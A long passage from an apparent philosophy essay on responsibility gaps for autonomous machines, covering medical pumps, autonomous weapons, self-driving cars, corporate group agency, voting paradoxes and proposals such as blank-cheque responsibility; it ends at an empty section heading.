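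But foreseeing a harm does not make someone blameworthy for it. Suppose nurses who set the dose by hand make a dangerous error once in 2,000 decisions, or 25 times a year. Replacing them with the pumps would prevent about 20 of those errors a year. The managers foresaw the other five but have a good justification for accepting them. Such a calculation rules out ignorance as an excuse, but it does not settle whether the risk was worth taking.

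### What a commander controls

Sparrow's officer also lacks control, since his orders influence the weapon's choice of target but do not determine it. In a 2019 article on killer robots, Johannes Himmelreich accepts that responsibility requires control and defines control strictly. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't. If she orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time, she controls whether it bombs the compound.

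Now suppose she sends the weapon to patrol a large region, out of radio contact, and to attack any legitimate targets it finds. It bombs a group of soldiers. She does not control whether it bombs those soldiers, because in similar situations the same order might have led it to a different target or to none. But she controls the broader outcome that the weapon is on patrol and might bomb someone, since without her order it would bomb no one. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome. He compares her with a killer who has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer is not excused by his lack of control over which victim dies.

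However, the killer wants someone to die, while the commander may have good intentions. Himmelreich compares a well-meaning commander to the head of a mountain rescue team who orders a risky attempt to save a climber who will otherwise die. The climber dies anyway, and so does a ranger. The head of the team must answer for her decision and may owe an apology to those it harmed, but she is not necessarily to blame. She is to blame if she was reckless or negligent.

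Himmelreich's argument therefore shows only that a commander can meet the control condition and must answer for taking the risk. He leaves open when she also deserves blame, which depends partly on her evidence and on the duties of her post. He does think she will usually have known enough, since everyone knows that weapons make mistakes and armies test theirs before using them.

Himmelreich also points out that three claims about the patrol cannot all be true:

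- The commander does not control this particular bombing.
- Responsibility requires control.
- The commander is responsible for this particular bombing.

Defenders of tracing deny that responsibility requires control over the harm itself, so they can blame her for the bombing. Himmelreich denies that she is responsible for this particular bombing, but holds her responsible for having risked it.

Under international law, a commander is criminally responsible for crimes by her human subordinates if she had effective control over them, knew or had reason to know about the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. She is at fault for her own failure to act. Punishing an autonomous weapon would serve no purpose, but a commander can stop using it. The case for blaming her is much stronger if she sends it out again after it has bombed people who were surrendering.

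### How many failures to tolerate

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, base their account of blame on how reliable a machine ought to be, since this determines whether a risk was reasonable. They first reject Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for the resulting deaths. It is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone who is not competent to use it, even if he nearly is. They accept that there can be a gap when nobody has armed the killers and sent them to do a job. In 1993, for example, two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen it, no one was fully responsible for his death.

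Every engineered system has what Simpson and Müller call a tolerance level, the degree of reliability it must have. Setting it means weighing the cost of making the system safer against the system's value, the harm expected from failures, and who would suffer it. Each person involved then has a part in meeting that standard. Suppose a bridge built for vehicles of up to five tons collapses. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, she is to blame, and probably so is the inspector who approved it. If the bridge collapsed because someone drove a seven-ton truck across it, the driver is to blame. With autonomous weapons, governments must regulate the design, engineers must build to the standard, and commanders must use the weapons only in the conditions the standard assumes.

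Even if everyone involved does their part, the weapon may still occasionally kill civilians, and no one will be to blame. Simpson and Müller call this a "permissible malfunction blameworthiness gap". They deny the gap Sparrow describes but accept this one, and argue that it does not make the weapon wrong to use.

It can be hard to tell whether a system has met its standard. Mefloquine, a malaria drug, can cause hallucinations. If the standard allows this side effect in one patient in 1,000, a single patient's hallucinations don't show whether the drug meets it. Similarly, if the standard for the pumps is one error in 10,000 decisions, eight errors in 50,000 would be weak evidence of a breach, because pumps that just meet the standard would make eight or more about 13 percent of the time. Fifteen errors would be strong evidence, because such pumps would make that many or more less than 0.1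 percent of the time. A patient's family may therefore be unable to tell from her case alone whether anyone was at fault.

One might object that no standard should allow a weapon to kill any civilians, since they never agreed to the risk. Simpson and Müller discuss this with an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, which reduces expected deaths to 20. A second reduces them to 11 but makes one million people five times as likely to die as before. Those people can object that others are safer at their expense. Simpson and Müller add a third policy that removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest, which reduces expected deaths to 10 without making anyone worse off.

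Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can resemble this last policy, keeping the army's own soldiers out of danger while exposing the enemy's civilians to less danger than human troops would. They call it a deep and difficult question whether the weapons really will be safer for civilians. They think weapons could pass this test first where civilians are rare or easy to identify, such as underwater.

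### Is there a gap at all?

Some philosophers deny that there is a gap. Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) that Sparrow describes an impossible machine, one that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. According to Robillard, an autonomous weapon is either a human institution in physical form or a genuine agent. If it is an institution, its decisions are those of the people behind it, much as a parking fine issued by a computer is the decision of whoever wrote the rules. If it is an agent, it is responsible for its own decisions and also has rights or interests.

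These options leave out agents that make their own decisions but are not fully responsible for them. A six-year-old who hits her brother has decided to do it, but she is not fully responsible, and the decision was not her parents'. Sparrow's weapon is supposed to be an agent of this kind. It is also hard to say that the pump's engineers decided to treat restlessness as pain, since none of them thought of it. Robillard could reply that they decided to let the training data determine such things. They did, but whether they deserve blame for the injury then depends on how carefully they made that choice, so the reply still relies on tracing blame to an earlier choice.

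Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises the argument as a dilemma. If a human is responsible for what the machine did, there is no gap. If no human is responsible and the machine cannot be, the demand for a culprit is a mistake, so there is again no gap.

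Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reach a similar conclusion from the principle that a person can have a reason to do something only if it is possible. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But if there is no one to blame, blaming someone is impossible, so there is no reason to do it and blame is not fitting. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that blame can still seem fitting because people mistakenly imagine an adult doing what the machine did. They should imagine a young child instead, and nobody thinks that a young child has escaped the blame an adult would deserve.

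In a companion article, *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard describes how people locate responsibility by demanding answers. If the patient's husband asks why nobody set an upper limit on the dose, the reply may reveal a good reason or a careless omission. *Find the Gap* agrees with Tigard that people routinely hold one another responsible even when knowledge and control are incomplete, but objects that he does not explain what justifies this. Its own justification is that holding people responsible helps make them more responsible. On that view, it matters whether anyone connected with the pump could learn to act better.

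### From blame to control

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that harms from autonomous machines are either blameless or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers, regulators or others. They think the real problem is a control gap, which exists when a machine falls short of the control it should have, meaning that it does not act as a being sensitive to moral reasons would. In practice, such a machine puts people at more risk than is morally acceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) add that the acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for people, because we forgive some failings that are part of being human.

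A control gap can exist before anyone gets hurt. If the acceptable rate for the pumps is one error in 100,000 decisions, pumps with an expected rate ten times higher have a control gap even in a year when they happen to make no errors. This makes the concept more useful to an engineer than a search for culprits, which starts after the harm. It also gives the people who build and regulate machines a duty to close the gap, whether through safer designs, human control or rules about where a machine may operate.

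However, measuring a machine's risk does not establish whether anyone is to blame for an injury. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call attempts to dismiss the responsibility gap as a false problem "deflationism", and consider them unsatisfactory. Veluwenkamp has since suggested revising the concept instead. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), he divides it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

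### Duties that come with a role

Roles help determine who must limit a machine's risks. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes role responsibility as an obligation to guard against a type of harm. A driver must guard against collisions, and a surgeon against harm during an operation. The company that provides an AI agent must enable people to oversee it, and the organisation that deploys the agent must appoint someone competent to do so. After an accident, these duties show where to look for fault. The paper concludes that these duties close the responsibility gap and may instead produce an abundance of responsible people, as Kiener had argued.

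Roles also affect what a person should have known. The Cambridge chapter gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and causes an accident because she does not know the rule. She is to blame because drivers have a duty to know it.

Breaking such a duty is a fault in its own right. An engineer who skips a required test is to blame for skipping it even if the pump never hurts anyone. A manager who puts an untrained nurse in charge of the pump is also at fault, as is a supervisor who ignores its alarms. But blaming the engineer for a patient's injury also requires showing that the test would probably have revealed the flaw. If it would not have, skipping it did not cause the injury.

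Traditional safety engineering makes these duties fairly clear. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, describe the usual steps. Engineers define what the system includes and what it does, list its possible dangers, add safety functions to deal with them, and test the result. If the first car of a new model passes, regulators can approve the whole model, because later cars will behave the same way. As long as a system's behaviour is understandable in principle, the engineers whose job is to analyse it have a duty to understand it.

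Blame is harder to trace when machines keep learning. Two pumps may leave the factory identical and behave differently after a month on different wards. Porter and colleagues point out that engineers may then be unable to tell a learning error from a design error. Engineers and users have a duty to provide excellent training data, but Porter and colleagues accept that a responsibility gap remains if the machine still causes harm that no one can explain.

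The duties of some roles are also unclear. Porter and colleagues wrote in 2018 that there was no established framework for the safety engineering of autonomous systems. Some of the AI practitioners interviewed for *No One to Blame* were still uncertain in 2026. One researcher in responsible AI wondered whether a developer was still accountable in a case that involved data, and another participant said the matter was not straightforward because AI systems are probabilistic. Da Silva adds that many AI cases have no one in a role like a military commander's. A chain of command, such as the one above the Patriot missile crews of 2003, gives particular officers the duty to supervise, but the owner of a self-driving car has no such position. Uncertainty about roles is not always an excuse, however, because a company may be negligent precisely for selling a dangerous machine without asking who will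 supervise it.

### Too little blame, or none

Even when harm can be traced to someone's earlier choice, that person may not deserve enough blame to match the harm. Suppose two groups of hospitals install the same pumps after the same inadequate tests. One group is among the lucky 0.7 percent that have no errors. The other has five errors, and five patients suffer brain damage. The managers of both groups made the same choice. If blame depends only on that choice, they deserve the same amount, and the five injuries don't increase it. If results matter too, the unlucky managers deserve more, but philosophers disagree about whether luck can make a person more blameworthy. The law often takes results into account. For example, a drunk driver who kills someone usually faces a much heavier sentence than one who gets home safely.

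Either way, the managers probably deserve less blame than a nurse who raised the dose by hand while she watched a patient's breathing fail. The Cambridge chapter concedes a similar point about a soldier who kills the wrong person because of a defect in a semi-autonomous drone. It suggests that most people would consider him less responsible than if he had used a pistol. Tracing in such cases leaves a responsibility deficit, in which someone is to blame but not as much as the harm warrants.

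Tracing blame also requires that someone could have known about the risk earlier. The hospital managers had an accurate error rate, but real tests can mislead. Pumps that err once in 10,000 decisions have about a 37 percent chance of getting through 10,000 representative tests without an error. A competent engineer knows this and will not conclude from such a result that the pumps never fail. She is harder to blame if the tests left out the patients for whom the pumps are dangerous and nobody had reason to suspect it.

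A defender of tracing can reply, as the HCSS paper does about weapons, that people who deploy an unpredictable machine know it is unpredictable. This is a good reply when the possible harm is enormous or the tests were hasty. But if knowing this were always enough to make someone blameworthy, the inventor of any new drug would be to blame for every unforeseen injury, and blame would no longer depend on fault. The Cambridge chapter accepts that there may be a gap when the consequences are unforeseeable.

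The careful developer poses a different problem because she foresees the harm. She has run every test and met every duty. Her pumps meet a sensible standard and make far fewer errors than nurses do, but they still injure five patients a year. Defenders of tracing answer that these injuries are accidents. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare the drunk driver with a sober one who hits someone because the sun was in her eyes. If the sober driver was neither negligent nor reckless, she is not to blame, however terrible the result, so no one has escaped deserved blame.

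I find no good reason to insist on a culprit here.

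## Holding the organisation responsible

Unlike the careful developer, who did nothing wrong, the people behind many products were each slightly careless. Companies build most autonomous systems, and hundreds of employees may work on a single one. If many of them make small mistakes that together kill someone, there may be a responsibility deficit, meaning that the employees' combined blame is too little for the death. Some philosophers answer that the company itself can deserve the rest of the blame.

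### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart use a stricter definition. According to a review of their book *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they say the problem occurs when a collective can reasonably bear responsibility for an outcome but none of its members can. Unlike Thompson's, their definition excludes cases in which some individuals are responsible but nobody can identify them. It also assumes that a collective can be responsible.

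When several people each commit a small fault, their individual shares of blame can add up to too little, because the harm depends on how the faults combine. Suppose a dangerous flaw in the pump's software must get past five checks, each by a different employee. A careful check misses the flaw 10 percent of the time, and a careless one misses it 50 percent of the time. If all five employees are careful, the probability that the flaw gets through is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If one is careless, the probability rises to 5 in 100,000. An employee who cuts corners while trusting her colleagues to be careful therefore expects to add a risk of only 4 in 100,000. But if all five cut corners, the probability is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. The five small increases add up to 20 in 100,000, which is less than a hundredth of the risk the employees create together.

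This calculation assumes that each employee had good reason to trust the others. If an employee knew that the other four were careless, she also knew that checking carefully herself would cut the risk from about 3.1 percent to 0.6 percent, so skipping the check would be a much worse fault. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* may have been such a case. List (2021) recounts in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that an inquiry found the ferry company sloppy from top to bottom, yet no one was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed appropriate. Employees who could see the sloppiness around them may have deserved more blame than they would for their own slips alone.

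Blame for a shared harm also need not be divided among the people who caused it. *Being implicated* describes Adam, who knowingly pours a toxic paint solvent into a lake. Many other people have poured in enough to kill the fish many times over, but a normally reliable source had told them it was harmless. Adam deserves indignation for his recklessness, but not for the death of the fish. The paper argues that if everyone had known the solvent was toxic, each of them could deserve indignation for the death of the fish as well. By the same reasoning, each of the five careless employees could be to blame for all of the patient's injury. This removes much of the deficit, but only when everyone who contributed was at fault.

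### When an organisation counts as an agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the best-known account of organisations as agents. List defines an agent as something that has beliefs about how things are and goals for how they should be, and can act on those beliefs to pursue those goals. Many companies, courts and states appear to meet this definition. List argues that economists cannot make sense of what a firm does without attributing goals to it, and that this is a provisional reason to think it has them. Pedestrians on a street do not form a group agent, because treating them as one explains nothing. Workers on strike do not form one either, although they act together.

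Many animals are agents in this sense, but people do not blame them for what they do. List therefore adds three conditions for responsibility, adapted from Pettit: the agent must be able to judge right and wrong and respond to those judgements, and it must meet the knowledge and control conditions. A company with a working ethics committee and compliance department can arguably meet all three. Unlike an animal, it can give a reasoned answer when outsiders raise a moral objection.

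Pettit's 2007 article "Responsibility Incorporated" answers the objection that a company controls nothing because only its employees ever act. It compares a company to boiling water in a sealed flask. One molecule cracks the glass, but the water's temperature made it almost certain that some molecule would. In the same way, a company can set its rules and incentives so that someone will sign the release form, whoever is at the desk. The company therefore controls whether the form gets signed, even though the employee controls her own signature.

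Pettit then argued that people should hold companies responsible, not just that they can. Otherwise, people could organise themselves so that together they cause harm for which no member deserves much blame. Blaming the company does not excuse its members. In List's view, a member shares responsibility if she knowingly carried out the company's action, authorised it as a director or owner, or designed the organisation that produced it. But he sees no reason why the members' shares should always add up to the responsibility the harm calls for. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), he concludes that the company's responsibility does not reduce to its members', and that this supports civil and even criminal liability for companies.

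### A car that no engineer would have released

A small vote shows how a company can reach a judgement that none of its members holds. Three engineers, Asha, Bruno and Clara, must decide whether to release a self-driving car that has a human operator on board. They vote separately on whether its sensing, its braking and its system for monitoring the operator are safe. The company releases the car if a majority approves each part:

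release ⇔ sensing safe ∧ braking safe ∧ monitoring safe.

| | Sensing safe? | Braking safe? | Monitoring safe? | Release the car? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bruno | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Clara | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each part passes by two votes to one, so the company releases the car. If the engineers had voted directly on the release, all three would have rejected it.

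Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma, and replacing one vote with the other does not fully solve it. If the company took majority votes on all four questions, it would declare every part safe and the car unfit for release, and its own findings could not explain the refusal. To keep its views consistent, it must sometimes depart from the majority view on a question. List cites mathematical results showing that this problem is general. They support his claim that a company's judgements can be its own, even though those judgements depend entirely on what its members think.

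Suppose the brakes fail and the car kills a cyclist. Bruno had warned about the brakes, but Asha and Clara had approved them, let us suppose on good evidence. None of the three experts on the committee believed the car was fit for the road, and each would have refused to release it, but the company released it. If Bruno had owned the company and released the car despite his doubts, he would have been reckless.

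The company's fault lies in what its procedure did with their doubts. Suppose that each engineer is right about a part 80 percent of the time, that a part is as likely to be safe as unsafe before anyone examines it, and that all these judgements and parts are independent. When the engineers split two to one, the dissenting vote cancels one of the others, so the part has an 80 percent chance of being safe. The chance that all three parts are safe is

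0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51.

The company has released a car with a nearly 50 percent chance of having an unsafe part. Its procedure recorded three uncertain verdicts as approvals, discarding the uncertainty that should have stopped the release. If the engineers had approved every part unanimously, the car would have had about a 95 percent chance of being safe. A competent company could have worked this out in advance, so this company's failure to do so looks like negligence.

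Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that Thompson and Pettit were too quick to infer a shortfall of individual responsibility. Asha could have stopped the release by voting against the brakes as well as the sensors, since she and Bruno would then have formed a majority against the brakes. Bruno and Clara could each have stopped it in a similar way. Pettit finds nobody responsible because he assumes that the engineers may not vote against their real opinion of a part, but Braham and van Hees think such a vote can be a reasonable option.

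Misreporting findings would cause other problems in a safety committee, but Asha had no need to do it if she could object at the meeting to releasing the car. If she saw the three results and kept quiet, she shares the blame. If the ballot was secret and she reasonably believed that her vote against the sensors would be enough, she has a good excuse. Whether the vote leaves a responsibility gap therefore depends on what the engineers knew and whether the procedure gave them a chance to object.

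### What the mathematics proves

Several researchers have tried to work out in general when a group's decision can leave no member responsible. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), set three conditions for responsibility. The person must be an autonomous agent, must have contributed causally to the outcome, and must have had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. An action contributes causally if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome.

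A *responsibility void* occurs when an outcome has some feature for which nobody is responsible. Braham and van Hees give the example of two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central. Each is responsible for where he went, but neither had an option that made missing the other less likely, so no one is responsible for the failure to meet.

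Responsibility can also be *fragmented*, with different people responsible for different features of an outcome. Suppose a hiring committee is split evenly between three candidates. Ben and Alice work on the theory of voting, and Charlie is an econometrician. The chairman's vote breaks the tie in Ben's favour. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the committee hiring a voting theorist, since a vote for Charlie would have made that less likely, but she is not responsible for it hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the committee hiring a man, but not for it hiring a voting theorist.

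Let F be the set of features of an outcome, and let Rᵢ be the set of features for which person i is responsible. A procedure is *complete* if it never produces a void, so that

R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ = F

however people act. It is *uniform* if Rᵢ = Rⱼ for any two people who are responsible for anything at all. Braham and van Hees prove that, when there are at least three possible outcomes,

complete and uniform ⇒ dictatorial,

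where a dictator is someone who can force any outcome, whatever the others do. Any procedure that shares power must therefore allow voids, fragmentation or both. The theorem does not show how often either will occur, since one possible combination of actions is enough to violate a condition. Nor does it show that voids are unavoidable. Braham and van Hees would accept fragmentation in order to rule them out. In the car company, one person might then be to blame for the weak brakes and another for the inattentive operator.

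Naumov and Tao, in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), reach a different result because they define responsibility differently. They study decisions that end in yes or no. A person is responsible for the result only if, at some stage, she had a strategy that was certain to prevent it whatever the others did. Let Wₐ(yes) be the set of stages from which person a can guarantee a yes, and Wₐ(no) the set from which she can guarantee a no. If everyone knows what has happened at earlier stages, some person is responsible for every possible result if and only if

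every path through the process contains a stage v that lies in both Wₐ(yes) and Wₐ(no) for some person a.

Every path must include a point where someone has the final say, though it need not be the same person on each path. Naumov and Tao call this an "elected dictatorship". One half of the proof is easy, because anyone who could have guaranteed either answer could have prevented the one that occurred.

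Their main example is the procedure for launching American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The President gives the order, and two officers must then turn keys that are 12 feet apart. If the missiles launch, all three people are responsible, because each of them could have prevented it. If the President gives the order and the missiles stay in their silos, no one is responsible, because neither officer could have guaranteed a launch alone.

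The two definitions lead to different conclusions about the self-driving car. Braham and van Hees would count all three engineers as responsible, since each could have made the release less likely by voting against every part. On Naumov and Tao's definition, none of them is responsible if they voted at the same time, because none of them could be sure of stopping the car. If Bruno and Clara had approved every part, for example, the car would have gone on sale however Asha voted. This definition is too strict as a test for blame. If five directors vote unanimously to hide a deadly defect when a majority would have sufficed, no single director could have prevented the decision, but all five are plainly to blame.

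Naumov and Tao also discuss work by Hein Duijf and Frederik Van De Putte (2022), who judge people by whether they made their best effort. Roughly, one vote is better than another at avoiding a decision if it avoids the decision whenever the other would, and in at least one case where the other would not. A member is responsible if a better vote was open to her. For the engineers, a vote against all three parts is better than any other, and if all of them had cast it, the car would have stayed in the factory. So whenever the company releases the car, at least one engineer did not cast that vote and is responsible, which means there is no void.

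This reasoning fails when the same answer can count for a decision in one case and against it in another. Suppose a software update is safe if a car's sensor and brake controller are both old or both new, and dangerous if they don't match. The engineers vote on whether each part is new, and the company installs the update if the two results match. An engineer who knows nothing about the other votes cannot tell whether answering "new" makes installation more or less likely. No vote is better than any other at preventing installation, so on this definition no one is responsible when the update disables the brakes. But an engineer who answered without looking at the car would still be negligent, so a void in the model is a gap in blame only if the members took proper care in answering.

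### Blaming the procedure

If the voting rule was bad, someone may be to blame for choosing it. List counts an organisation's designers among those who can share responsibility for what it does, and Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, returned to the problem of many hands, treating it as a question of design. If a manager introduced the rule without asking how it handled split votes, we can trace the cyclist's death to that earlier faulty choice, just as we trace a drunk driver's crash to the first drink.

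A better rule would let any engineer block the release by rejecting a single part. Asha, Bruno and Clara would each have stopped the car. This rule would also close the gap for releases under Naumov and Tao's strict definition, because everyone who let a car through could have prevented its release. But the company would hold back more safe cars, and there might be nobody to blame for the deaths those cars would have prevented. That gap is preferable if deaths from a dangerous release are the greater worry.

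If a procedure's designer can be blamed, blaming the company as well seems unnecessary. But often a procedure has no designer. One manager adds a form, another drops a meeting, and a third stops reading the minutes, each for a sensible reason. A company's safety culture, which became an issue after the Uber crash in Tempe, can develop in this way. The case for blaming the company itself is strongest when nobody designed the procedure, because the company could have reviewed its own procedures even though no employee had the job of doing so. Critics can still ask why the directors gave nobody that job.

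### From companies to machines

List thinks that anyone who accepts that companies can be responsible should be open to the idea that machines can be too. He describes a company as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. In both cases, humans are responsible if they knowingly operated, authorised or designed the agent, but their shares may not add up to full responsibility for what it did. He does not think unpredictability alone excuses a machine's makers, but he agrees with Matthias that responsibility gaps are possible.

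List proposes that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to bear responsibility or a legal representative takes on full responsibility for it. Engineers could try to meet the first condition by programming moral rules into the machine or by training it on examples of good decisions. Rules are easier to check than the results of training, but they are hard to write down completely, and training may capture human judgement better. Where neither works, he suggests strict liability for owners or operators.

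Da Silva objects in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* (2022) that requiring moral machines is too demanding, because building them is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. He adds that an agreement to transfer liability can plausibly fill a gap only by relying on principles of group responsibility that need their own justification. This is a serious problem for the second option, since a contract can make a company liable but not blameworthy.

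The comparison also has a weak point, which List acknowledges. People make up a company, but they only build a machine and switch it on. When a company answers a moral objection, some of its members understand the objection. List replies that a machine might gain the same ability by other means, and that only having the ability matters. That may be true of future machines. For now, this difference between companies and machines is a reason to accept that a well-run carmaker can be to blame while denying that its car can.

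### Can a company deserve blame?

A company does not feel guilt or pain. *Responsibility of Groups* accepts that groups lack their members' inner experience but holds that some, including companies, can still act intentionally and be responsible for what they do. Anyone who thinks that only beings with feelings can deserve blame will reject this, for the same reason that they reject The Gradient's idea of a guilty robot. List cites work by Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä arguing that neither robots nor collective agents can be morally responsible.

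A defender of corporate blame can point to what people do on a company's behalf. For example, a new chief executive may apologise for deaths that happened before she joined. She is acknowledging a wrong that the company did, not confessing to one of her own or expressing a bystander's sympathy. She can also change the procedure that led to the wrong. A company can therefore be blamed if the point of blame is to demand this kind of response, but not if blame requires someone who deserves to suffer.

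*The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* disputes Pettit's second step. It grants that companies can bear moral responsibility but argues that attributing it to them serves no useful purpose that we could not achieve in other ways, and conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society. The cyclist's family could receive compensation, and a regulator could order a new voting rule, without anyone condemning the company. But the family would then have no acknowledgement that the death was a wrong rather than an accident. A company that pays without admitting fault treats the death like storm damage, although its own experts had given it every reason to keep the car off the road.

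Punishment is harder to defend because it harms people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a court fines the carmaker $50 million and the company has ten million shares. If shareholders bear the whole cost, they lose $5 a share. A pension fund that bought 200,000 shares last week loses $1 million, while the manager who chose the voting rule may have sold her shares and retired. If the company cuts jobs to pay the fine, a cleaner who is laid off may suffer more than any director.

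Punishing a guilty person can also hurt innocent people, as when a parent goes to prison. But the parent suffers too, whereas all the suffering from a corporate fine falls on people other than the company. Shareholders accept financial risk in return for profit, and some of that profit may have come from spending too little on safety, so a fine is easier to justify as a cost of ownership than as a punishment they deserve. That reasoning does less to justify the harm to the cleaner. List mentions another sanction, restricting a company's permission to operate. An order to keep the car off the road until the company has changed its procedure targets the fault more directly, although it may also lead to job losses.

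### Several firms and a state

None of this helps directly when no single organisation made the decision. Suppose a carmaker buys sensors from one firm and brakes from another, and pays a third to monitor the operators. Each supplier tests its own part, and a state agency licenses the car after checking that every part has a certificate, but nobody checks whether the parts are safe together. The four companies and the agency may each be group agents. But they have no shared procedure for reaching a judgement, so they do not together form a group agent that could be to blame, as the company was in the voting example.

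*Being implicated* suggests that if every one of them was careless, each could still be to blame for the death. The carmaker is the most obvious culprit, since it put the parts together and sold the car. The agency may be at fault for licensing the car without making anyone responsible for testing it as a whole. People can also be to blame for failing to organise. If the firms knew that their parts might interact dangerously and could easily have set up a joint safety committee, the lack of one does not excuse them. A regulator could prevent the problem by refusing a licence until one organisation agrees to answer for the whole car.

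These replies do not apply when the contributors could not have organised themselves. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* considers an AI system that learns a bias already present in the English language. The paper suggests that responsibility might extend to the whole community of English speakers, past and present, though it describes collective responsibility as far more controversial than collective agency. English speakers have no board, procedure or other way to make decisions together. A company that sells the system may be to blame for not testing it for bias, but no one designed the process that put the bias into the language.

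## Taking responsibility in advance, without blame

No one can fairly blame English speakers for the bias in their language, but someone could still try to remove it from the AI system. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed a theory of responsibility for such problems. Her best-known example was sweatshop clothing. Someone who buys a cheap shirt has usually done nothing blameworthy, yet millions of such purchases keep the sweatshops in business. Young argued that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a duty to help change it. How much each person should do depends on their power over the process, how much they gain from it, their interest in changing it, and whether they can act with others.

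Young held that people who neglect this duty deserve criticism but not blame. Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to Young's last book, objected that once the time to act has passed, anyone who ignored the duty is guilty of having ignored it. Nussbaum seems right, so a forward-looking duty can lead to blame later. But people who carry out the duty remain blameless, so the idea is useful for cases like the careful developer's, where nobody was at fault.

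### The blank cheque

Young's duty falls on very large numbers of people, whereas Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, want one person to volunteer for responsibility. They accept most of Sparrow's argument but think he overlooked this possibility. Before an army deploys autonomous weapons, a president or general could accept responsibility for whatever the weapons do, including things no one could have predicted. Champagne and Tonkens call this a blank cheque because the extent of the responsibility is left open, though it is clear who has accepted it.

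The signatory needs no causal connection to the harm apart from her agreement. Champagne and Tonkens compare this to the word "chair", which refers to chairs only because people treat it as doing so. They admit that scapegoating also attaches blame to someone through a decision, but argue that their proposal is fairer because the signatory is senior, knows that the weapons make their own decisions, and agrees freely. If someone forces her to sign, that person is responsible instead. In return for the risk, she enjoys the prestige of high office, and she also receives the praise if the weapons behave well.

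A proposed precedent for taking responsibility in advance is the ship's captain. She takes the blame for her officers' misconduct, even when nobody can trace it to anything she did, because she accepted this when she took command.

Champagne and Tonkens also expect blank cheques to prevent harm. A general who faces punishment for a massacre has a strong reason to make sure the weapons don't cause one, and if no one will sign, the army should not use them. Champagne and Tonkens suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign. They answer the cynical objection that a new volunteer would come forward after every disaster by arguing that leaders would learn from what happened to earlier signatories.

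This incentive could discourage good uses of a machine as well as reckless ones. In the earlier example, the pumps prevented about 20 dangerous errors a year. If the hospitals' director had to accept punishment for every error by a pump but not for errors by nurses, she could protect herself by rejecting the pumps, although this would put her patients in more danger. A general might likewise send human troops instead of the weapons, even if the troops would kill more civilians.

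### A signature is not a fault

Suppose the director signs anyway. She chose the pumps on good evidence, had them tested and monitored them for problems. Five patients still suffer brain damage. Champagne and Tonkens hold that someone who signs a blank cheque is "justifiably subject to punishment", but it is hard to see what she would be guilty of.

Maximilian Kiener puts the objection as a dilemma. If the signatory was not at fault, blaming her is inappropriate, and her signature cannot change that. If she was at fault, she already deserved blame, and the signature adds nothing. He argues that this holds on the main theories of blame, which treat it as a negative moral judgement, an emotion such as resentment, or a change in one's relationship with the wrongdoer, because each of these reactions makes sense only as a response to a fault. A person cannot make herself a fitting object of blame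 by announcing that she is one, just as she cannot make herself a fitting object of hatred that way.

Champagne and Tonkens appeal to medical research, where a volunteer's informed consent transfers some responsibility to her. A volunteer who accepts a known risk and then falls ill has given up some of her right to complain, but she is not to blame for her illness. Consent can determine who bears a burden without making that person guilty. The same seems true of the captain. Her navy may have good reasons to remove her from command, but people would be wrong to think less of her for misconduct she could not have prevented.

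If the law punished the signatory without calling her blameworthy, it would be holding her strictly liable. Kiener points out that strict liability offences are usually minor, carry little stigma and burden the people who profit from a dangerous activity. Killing civilians is not minor, and a commander is not the main beneficiary of a war. Her consent would make the punishment fairer if she could refuse responsibility case by case, but then there might be no one to punish. If the job required her to accept all responsibility in advance, there would always be someone to punish, but she would have little control over what she could be punished for.

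A promise to answer for a machine therefore leaves the gap in blameworthiness unchanged, but it can still give someone duties to explain, apologise, repair the damage and prevent a recurrence.

### Answering for a machine

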